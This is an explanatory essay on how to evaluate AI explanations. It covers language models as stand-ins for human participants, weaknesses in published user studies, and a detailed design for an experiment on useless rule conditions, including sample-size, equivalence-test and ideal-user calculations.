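Researchers can use a language model in place of human participants without a theory of how people read explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the first of Celar and Byrne's experiments on counterfactual and causal explanations. The two best models reproduced six of its nine statistical results. They did best at predicting the app's decisions and worst at rating their own confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the published experiment may have been in the models' training data.

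*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) reported a much larger test. It adapted five human studies for 14 models and compared each model's ranking of the explanations with people's. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so swapping two neighbours in a correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and a random ranking has a positive correlation half the time. In the teaching study, 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation. That is more than expected by chance, although the models were trained on similar text, so their results aren't independent.

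The human rankings are uncertain too. The teaching study was the SafeLimit experiment by Warren and colleagues, where counterfactual explanations did not reliably outperform causal ones. A model therefore received the top score for matching a ranking that a second group of people might not have produced. The researchers had also replaced alcohol and body weight with unnamed variables to prevent the models from using prior knowledge. This removed the everyday knowledge that the human participants had used.

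More capable models were not consistently better stand-ins for human participants. GPT-5 mini scored 0.88 overall and the larger Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61. The models classified short texts so well unaided that explanations could add little, so Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. This problem is likely to grow as models improve, because results from a model that never needs an explanation can't show whether the explanation would help someone who does.

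*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared the size of effects and found worse agreement between language models and people. In the human study, people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers varied in topic and in how certain the AI sounded. The closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between topics were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming that topic made no difference would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu estimated that a second human sample of the same size would have been off by about 3.5. They tested only open models, several of them small, so stronger ones might do better.

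False positives may be the most serious problem for anyone comparing explanations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model with both rates would produce an effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one, so a developer could learn almost nothing from its positive results.

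Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones and to exaggerate effects. Low variation would hide results like Baer and colleagues' finding that correct highlighting helped some people work out the whole rule and left others guessing. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that the answers can also change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options.

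### Prediction without a mechanism

Some of these faults might disappear if researchers trained a model on human behaviour. Centaur is a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than models specialised for each task. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that it contains no account of how people think. They argue that, given suitable data, it would learn equally well to imitate people whose memories improve over time, which a serious theory of memory would rule out.

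A developer who only wants to know which of two displays works better still has reason to care about a model's mechanism, because she usually wants to know about a new display. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models fail in situations too far from their training data. The mechanism of a model like CoAX gives her some idea of when to distrust it. For example, CoAX has no setting for boredom, so she has reason to doubt its prediction that attributions become more useful as the number of attributes grows to nine.

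### Uses for simulated readers

Simulation can rule out an explanation that lacks the necessary information. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program to do the participant's task using exactly the information the participant would see. If the program can't learn the task, people probably can't either. If it can, that is much weaker evidence that people can, because the program may use patterns that no person would notice.

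Cognitive models can also suggest what to test. Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate up to 13 practice cases and four attribution methods, which would have taken many separate experiments with people, and they present the results as hypotheses. They could also use CoAX to choose test cases. A case is worth including if a reader who adds up scores would answer it differently from one who matches patterns in them, since people's answers will show which strategy they use.

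Simulated answers can contribute to the final estimate if researchers correct them with human data, a method that Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose a language model predicts that 80 per cent of a large sample will answer correctly with a new explanation. The researchers also test 100 people from whom the model predicted 78 per cent correct answers, but only 65 per cent answer correctly. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts this 13-point error from the large sample's figure, which gives 67 per cent. The result is more precise than the human data alone only if the model predicts differences between people or cases reasonably well. The researchers must also measure the error on the population they want to study, so a correction based on students would not make the estimate valid for doctors.

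## What a user study would need to show

A simulated reader can suggest which display to test, but a claim about what people understand needs evidence from people. Suppose a developer reads that people overrate long rules, and adds a warning to her software. To justify the warning fully, researchers would have to show four things:

- The effect occurs with explanations from real models.
- It changes what readers understand or decide, as well as what they like.
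- The warning works better than the same display without it, and causes no new errors.
- All of this holds for the people who will use the software.

One study seldom shows all four. It doesn't have to, as long as its conclusions go no further than its evidence.

### What current studies leave out

Suh and colleagues, among others, found that most papers on explanation methods include no test on people. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers that do. It reports that most of these studies lack reproducibility, don't discuss their limitations, include no baseline or placebo explanations, and use participants and settings that are little like the real ones.

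To show whether an explanation helps, a user study needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, point out that a study which only compares explanation methods with one another will always rank one as best, even if people would do as well with no explanation. Their review of 97 papers shows that this could happen. Where researchers included a group without explanations, the explanations usually made people feel that they understood the model better, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results, and about half of the papers on trust found no clear improvement.

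The result can also depend on the test. In one of the 97 papers, a transparent model made people better at editing an input to change the output, but not reliably better at predicting the output (forward simulation). *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes helped, but that no effect, or even worse performance, was "quite common".

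Many studies still rely on people's ratings of explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and had a language model write explanations that used the same cues. Another 166 people compared these with explanations that highlighted words, and rated the written ones as more understandable, more persuasive and better support for decisions. But an explanation can be persuasive when the classifier is wrong. To show that the written explanations support decisions, the researchers would have to compare how many reviews people judged correctly with each kind of explanation.

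In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman read 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022 to see whether researchers limited their conclusions to the people they tested. In 150 of the studies (68 per cent), at least one conclusion referred to "people" or "users" in general, or otherwise went beyond the study. In 107 of the 152 studies that tested only lay people, there was no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, which affects how people respond to explanations.

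The 68 per cent figure partly reflects how papers word their claims, because a single broad sentence put a paper in this group even if the paper stated its limits elsewhere. Peters and Carman suggest changing "people prefer" to "participants preferred", which makes the sentence safer but gives a hospital no more information about its own doctors.

Their other main finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that researchers gave no reason for the number of participants in 194 of the 220 papers (88 per cent). Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

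### A study of useless conditions

The experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues did not establish whether people find a rule more believable merely because it has another condition, since the paired rules also differed in content. A better-controlled experiment would add a condition to a rule and change nothing else.

The researchers would start with 40 rules that an algorithm had learned from several real data sets. The rules should have a confidence of between 60 and 85 per cent, because nobody can overrate a rule that is always right. For each rule, the researchers would look for an extra condition that every matching case already meets. In the invented collection of 1,000 mushrooms, 200 have brown spores, and 120 of those are edible. If all 200 also have a single ring, a rule that mentions both the ring and the spores still matches the same 200 mushrooms and is still right about 120 of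 them. The extra condition is therefore useless, regardless of what the researchers or participants believe about rings.

Participants would read the rules in one of three versions.

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Short | IF spores are brown THEN mushroom is edible |
| Extra condition | IF spores are brown AND ring number is one THEN mushroom is edible |
| Placebo | IF spores, one of the recorded attributes, are brown THEN mushroom is edible |

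The placebo text is as long as the extra condition but states no condition. If both raise belief by the same amount, readers are responding to the length of the text.

Half of the people who read each version would also see the rule's confidence and support as counts and percentages. For example, a rule might be right for 120 of the 200 mushrooms it matches (60 per cent), and those 120 might be 12 per cent of the collection. The researchers would randomly assign people to the resulting six groups. Each person would judge eight of the 40 rules, all in the same version. Nobody would see a short rule beside its longer twin, because the comparison might suggest that the extra condition must matter, as it may have in the Linda problem.

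The groups without numbers show what readers assume, but they can't show that readers are wrong, because longer rules usually are more accurate. Once readers see the numbers, they have no reason to rate the longer rule as more accurate.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline set a general requirement that researchers can call people biased only if those people had enough information to work out the best answer. In their example, participants use a model's predictions to decide whether to book flights. They know the model is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are late or exactly what the model's confidence score means. If participants follow wrong predictions, the researchers can't conclude that they rely on the model too much, because even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out how much to rely on it.

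### What to ask, and whom to leave out

The main question would be "Of the next 100 mushrooms that meet these conditions, how many will be edible?" The correct answer for the brown-spore rule is 60 in all three versions. Participants would also rate on a seven-point scale how convincing they find the rule. Those who had not seen the numbers would estimate how many of the 1,000 mushrooms the rule matches. Higher estimates for the longer rule would mean that people had committed the conjunction fallacy or misread "and".

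A bonus could encourage people to report what they believe. The researchers would pick one of the person's eight rules at random, draw a mushroom that matches it, and pay

bonus = $1 × [1 − (q − y)²]

where q is the person's estimate as a proportion, and y is 1 if the mushroom is edible and 0 if it is poisonous. Someone who believes that 60 per cent are edible can expect 76 cents if she reports 60 per cent, 67 cents if she reports 90 and 60 cents if she reports 100. Payments with this property, where an honest answer has the highest expected value, are called proper scoring rules. If the mushroom turns out to be poisonous, her estimate was still correct, so the researchers should compare it with 60 per cent and not with the mushroom.

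After the main task, everyone would see the same new two-condition rule and four pictures of mushrooms: one that meets both conditions, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither. A person who says the rule covers three of them has read "and" as joining two groups, so that meeting either condition is enough. The check comes last so that it can't teach anyone the right reading before the main task. Everyone who fails it would stay in the main analysis, because removing them would probably also remove careless readers, a problem that made the second experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues hard to interpret. The researchers could then see whether the effect is larger among people who misread "and".

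The researchers would exclude only people who failed two attention checks unrelated to rules. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a chatbot that helps people interpret explanations, used a similar criterion and kept 316 of its 320 participants. The researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group. If the least patient readers quit because of the longer rules, the groups could differ despite random assignment.

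### Predictions that can fail

Before collecting data, the researchers would register what each account predicts for people's estimates.

| Account | Numbers hidden | Numbers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards extra conditions | Extra condition highest | Extra condition highest |
| More text looks more thorough | Extra condition and placebo equal, short lower | Same |
| Sensible guess that conditions help | Extra condition highest | No difference |
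| Weak evidence effect | No clear prediction | Extra condition lowest |

The decisive comparison is between the extra condition and the placebo when people can see the numbers. If people give higher estimates in the extra condition, they are making an error that neither the text's length nor a sensible guess can explain. A difference too small to matter would count against the bias, provided the study was large enough to detect a bigger one.

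Many people may copy the 60 per cent from the screen. That would be a useful result, because it would mean showing the confidence figure prevents the error. People might still rate the longer rule as more convincing while giving the same estimate for both. The extra condition would then have made the rule seem more plausible without changing how often people expect it to be right, and a developer who cares about decisions would have little reason to intervene.

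If the bias does appear, a second experiment could test a remedy, such as a note warning that some conditions may add nothing. It would compare the display with and without the note. In half of the rules the extra condition would be useless, and in the other half it would matter, like the broad gills that raised the confidence of the brown-spore rule from 60 to 90 per cent. The note should bring readers' estimates down to 60 when the extra condition is useless and leave them at 90 when it matters. Readers might instead start to ignore useful conditions like the gills as well, and a test that included only useless conditions would miss this error.

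### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. They usually express it as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a d of 0.3 is a difference of 4.5 points. When each person gives one answer, the number needed in each group is

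n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no true effect. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80 per cent, meaning the study will detect a true difference of 0.3 four times out of five.

Both figures are conventions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the number of participants to about 296 per group. It cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate with the same pattern.

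The assumed effect size matters even more than the threshold. *Explanation Navigator* assumed a medium-sized effect, which required 53 people per condition. With one answer from each person, groups of that size would detect a difference of 0.3 only about a third of the time.

In the rule study each person judges eight rules, which helps less than it seems to. Someone who gives a high estimate for one rule will tend to give high estimates for others, so her eight answers contain less information than single answers from eight people. If each person gives m answers, and the correlation between any two answers from the same person is r, the number of answers has to increase by a factor of

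1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 8 and r = 0.3 the factor is 3.1. Each group then needs 175 × 3.1 ≈ 543 answers, which 68 people can provide. A researcher who forgot the correction would recruit only 22 people per group, and their 176 answers would give as much information as about 57 independent ones. Having each person judge more rules reduces the number of people needed, but never below about 53 per group (175 × 0.3).

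### How many rules

The 40 rules in the experiment are also only a sample, and a developer wants to know about rules in general. An extra condition about rings might sound expert and make people believe a rule more, while one about cap colour might sound trivial and make them believe it less. The ten pairs of mushroom rules that Fürnkranz and colleagues used were too few to generalise from, however many people judged them.

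If the effect varies between rules with a standard deviation of s, then using a sample of k rules adds an uncertainty of s/√k to the average effect. Suppose the average is 0.3 and s is 0.4. With ten rules, the added uncertainty is 0.4/√10 ≈ 0.13, and the study would have at most a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect, however many people took part. With 40 rules, the added uncertainty falls to 0.06, and increasing each group from 68 people to 104 restores 80 per cent power.

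The number of explanations sampled also limits studies of whether computed scores predict people's opinions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven such scores with people's ratings, using 25 or 30 explanations from each data set. Its power analysis, based on the number of explanations rather than people, found that the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 explanations. The researchers argue that a score with a correlation too weak for the study to detect reliably would be of little practical use. That is a fair reason to start with a small sample, but a non-significant result would not show whether a score was useless or moderately good.

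### Showing that an effect is absent

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. Peters and Carman, for example, expected papers with broad conclusions to have larger samples if those conclusions had enough support. They found a correlation of 0.17 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061). They report this as no evidence of a link and take it to mean that many of the conclusions lacked support. But the interval includes a moderate link as well as none, and the link became significant when they left out 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed.

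To show that an effect is absent, researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and then test whether the data rule out anything that large in either direction. This is an equivalence test. In the rule study, the researchers might decide that a difference below 0.3 doesn't justify changing the software. They would conclude that the extra condition has no important effect if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion when the true difference is zero, each group needs

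n = 2 × (1.64 + 1.28)² / 0.3² ≈ 190

people who give one answer each. With eight answers per person and 40 rules that vary as before, this becomes about 120 people per group, or 720 for all six groups. Without the equivalence test, the study could support the bias but never count against it.

### What an ideal user could gain

Even a well-run study can find no benefit because the task left nothing for an explanation to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should first state the decision the explanation is meant to help with, including the options, the unknown fact that determines which option is best, the information the user has, and the payoff for each result. Researchers can then calculate how well an ideal user would do, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the unknown fact and always chooses the option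 with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a forager has to label 100 mushrooms, 60 edible and 40 poisonous, and gets a point for each correct label. If she ignores the mushrooms' attributes, the best she can do is call them all edible, which scores 60 points. An ideal user who reads every recorded attribute scores 90. The 30-point difference is the most anyone could gain by using the attributes, with or without an explanation. If the difference were only two points, there would be no reason to test explanations on this task.

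The researchers next measure how well people do without explanations. A group of participants labels the mushrooms with the model's predictions but no explanations, and the researchers calculate how well an ideal user would score if she saw only those labels. If she would score 85, the labels already contain most of the useful information, leaving five points to gain. After this step, the researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not. A gain of two points would then be two of the five available, although it is small compared with the original 30.

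On this approach, an ideal user, who sees the whole input and knows everything it implies, gains nothing from most explanations. A feature attribution, for example, is calculated from the input and the model's prediction, so it contains no information she lacks. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the information they have. That includes everyone, but a developer should still be able to say what her users are missing and how the explanation will help them notice it. In the rule study, an ideal user would ignore an extra condition that every matching mushroom meets, so any change it causes in people's estimates makes those estimates worse.

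Guo and colleagues applied the method to a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The best fixed policy scored about 0.5, and an ideal user could add about 0.12. The researchers derived the human decisions by applying a set of rules to radiologists' reports, rather than by running an experiment. The calculated gain also depends on how they grouped similar X-rays, which they had to do because a method that treated every image as unique would have appeared to predict perfectly.

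Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the one by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations of book and beer reviews gave an ideal user almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already contained. The explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and 1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure, though they did the calculation after the results were known.

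In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting of influential words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Highlighting of random words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlighting helped almost as much as highlighting chosen by the explanation method, and the intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading of the text. Without the random version, the researchers could have credited all ten points to the method. A developer who had screened explanations by how much information they would give an ideal user would also have wrongly expected random highlighting to fail, because it should carry very little information of its own.

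In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count a model's uncertainty as an explanation, since the probability that a prediction is correct bears directly on the decision. One reader replied that explanations have purposes besides improving decisions. He imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics because the department mistreats women. Once she knows the reason, she might enrol out of indignation. In a study that used later regret as the measure, the explanation would count as harmful. Hullman agrees that a full account should cover cases where the researcher has misjudged what the user wants. The benchmark is most useful when people agree on the goal, as in deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

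### Cost and expert participants

Lay participants are not very expensive. *Explanation Navigator* paid them $6.10 each for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, paying the 720 people in the rule study would cost about $4,400, plus the recruitment platform's fees. A researcher who can't afford this could drop the groups without numbers, which would halve the cost and keep the decisive comparison.

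Recruiting enough participants is harder when they must be experts. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, and cite a review of expert research in which most studies had between five and ten experts. A study in which ten doctors each use both versions of a display would reliably detect an average difference between the versions only if it was about as large as the standard deviation of that difference across doctors. Having each doctor judge many cases makes her own average more precise but doesn't make the ten doctors more representative of the profession.

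Many questions don't need experts. Researchers can first use lay participants to test whether people misread "and" or overlook a sample size, and reserve doctors' time for questions that depend on medical knowledge. A small expert study can then look for signs that the lay results don't carry over to experts. It should report the range of effects consistent with its data, not just whether the difference was significant. Explanations of loan refusals are meant for ordinary applicants, so an online sample is much closer to the real audience, though applicants have more at stake.

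*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) reports that realistic studies take a lot of time and money. It also reports that popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the practical tasks studied. In one task, people matched submitted papers to reviewers. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile worked better than either model explanations or no explanation, though the highlights revealed nothing about the model. A study meant to guide a purchase should therefore compare model explanations with the best simple aid as well as with no explanation.

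### Models that change

A study of an AI product may be out of date before it is published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to use one model version throughout the experiment, record its prompts and settings, and treat the result as evidence about that configuration. It also warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission. If an online participant pasted a rule into a chatbot and asked how convincing it was, the experiment would partly measure the chatbot's response.

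How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what the researchers varied. If they compared the explanations of two language models, the next release may reverse the result. If they added a useless condition to a rule with a confidence of 60 per cent, the result is about how people read rules, so it will apply to a newer model that produces the same display. Readers also change as they get used to AI, but probably more slowly than the models do. This is a reason to test features that many systems share, and to publish the materials so that others can repeat the test with a new model.

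### When computation is enough

A functional evaluation is enough when the claim isn't about people. A developer can measure how often the rules she extracted from a neural network match the network's predictions, and report a figure such as 95 per cent, without recruiting participants. If she claimed that doctors could now anticipate what the network will do, she would have to test that with doctors. Functional evaluation can also narrow twenty candidate displays to the two or three worth testing with people.

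A computed score can replace a user study only if experiments have already linked that score to what people can do, and only within the range of scores those experiments tested. Baer and colleagues found such a link for highlighted curves, but at the lower end of their range, making an explanation more correct did not reliably help people.
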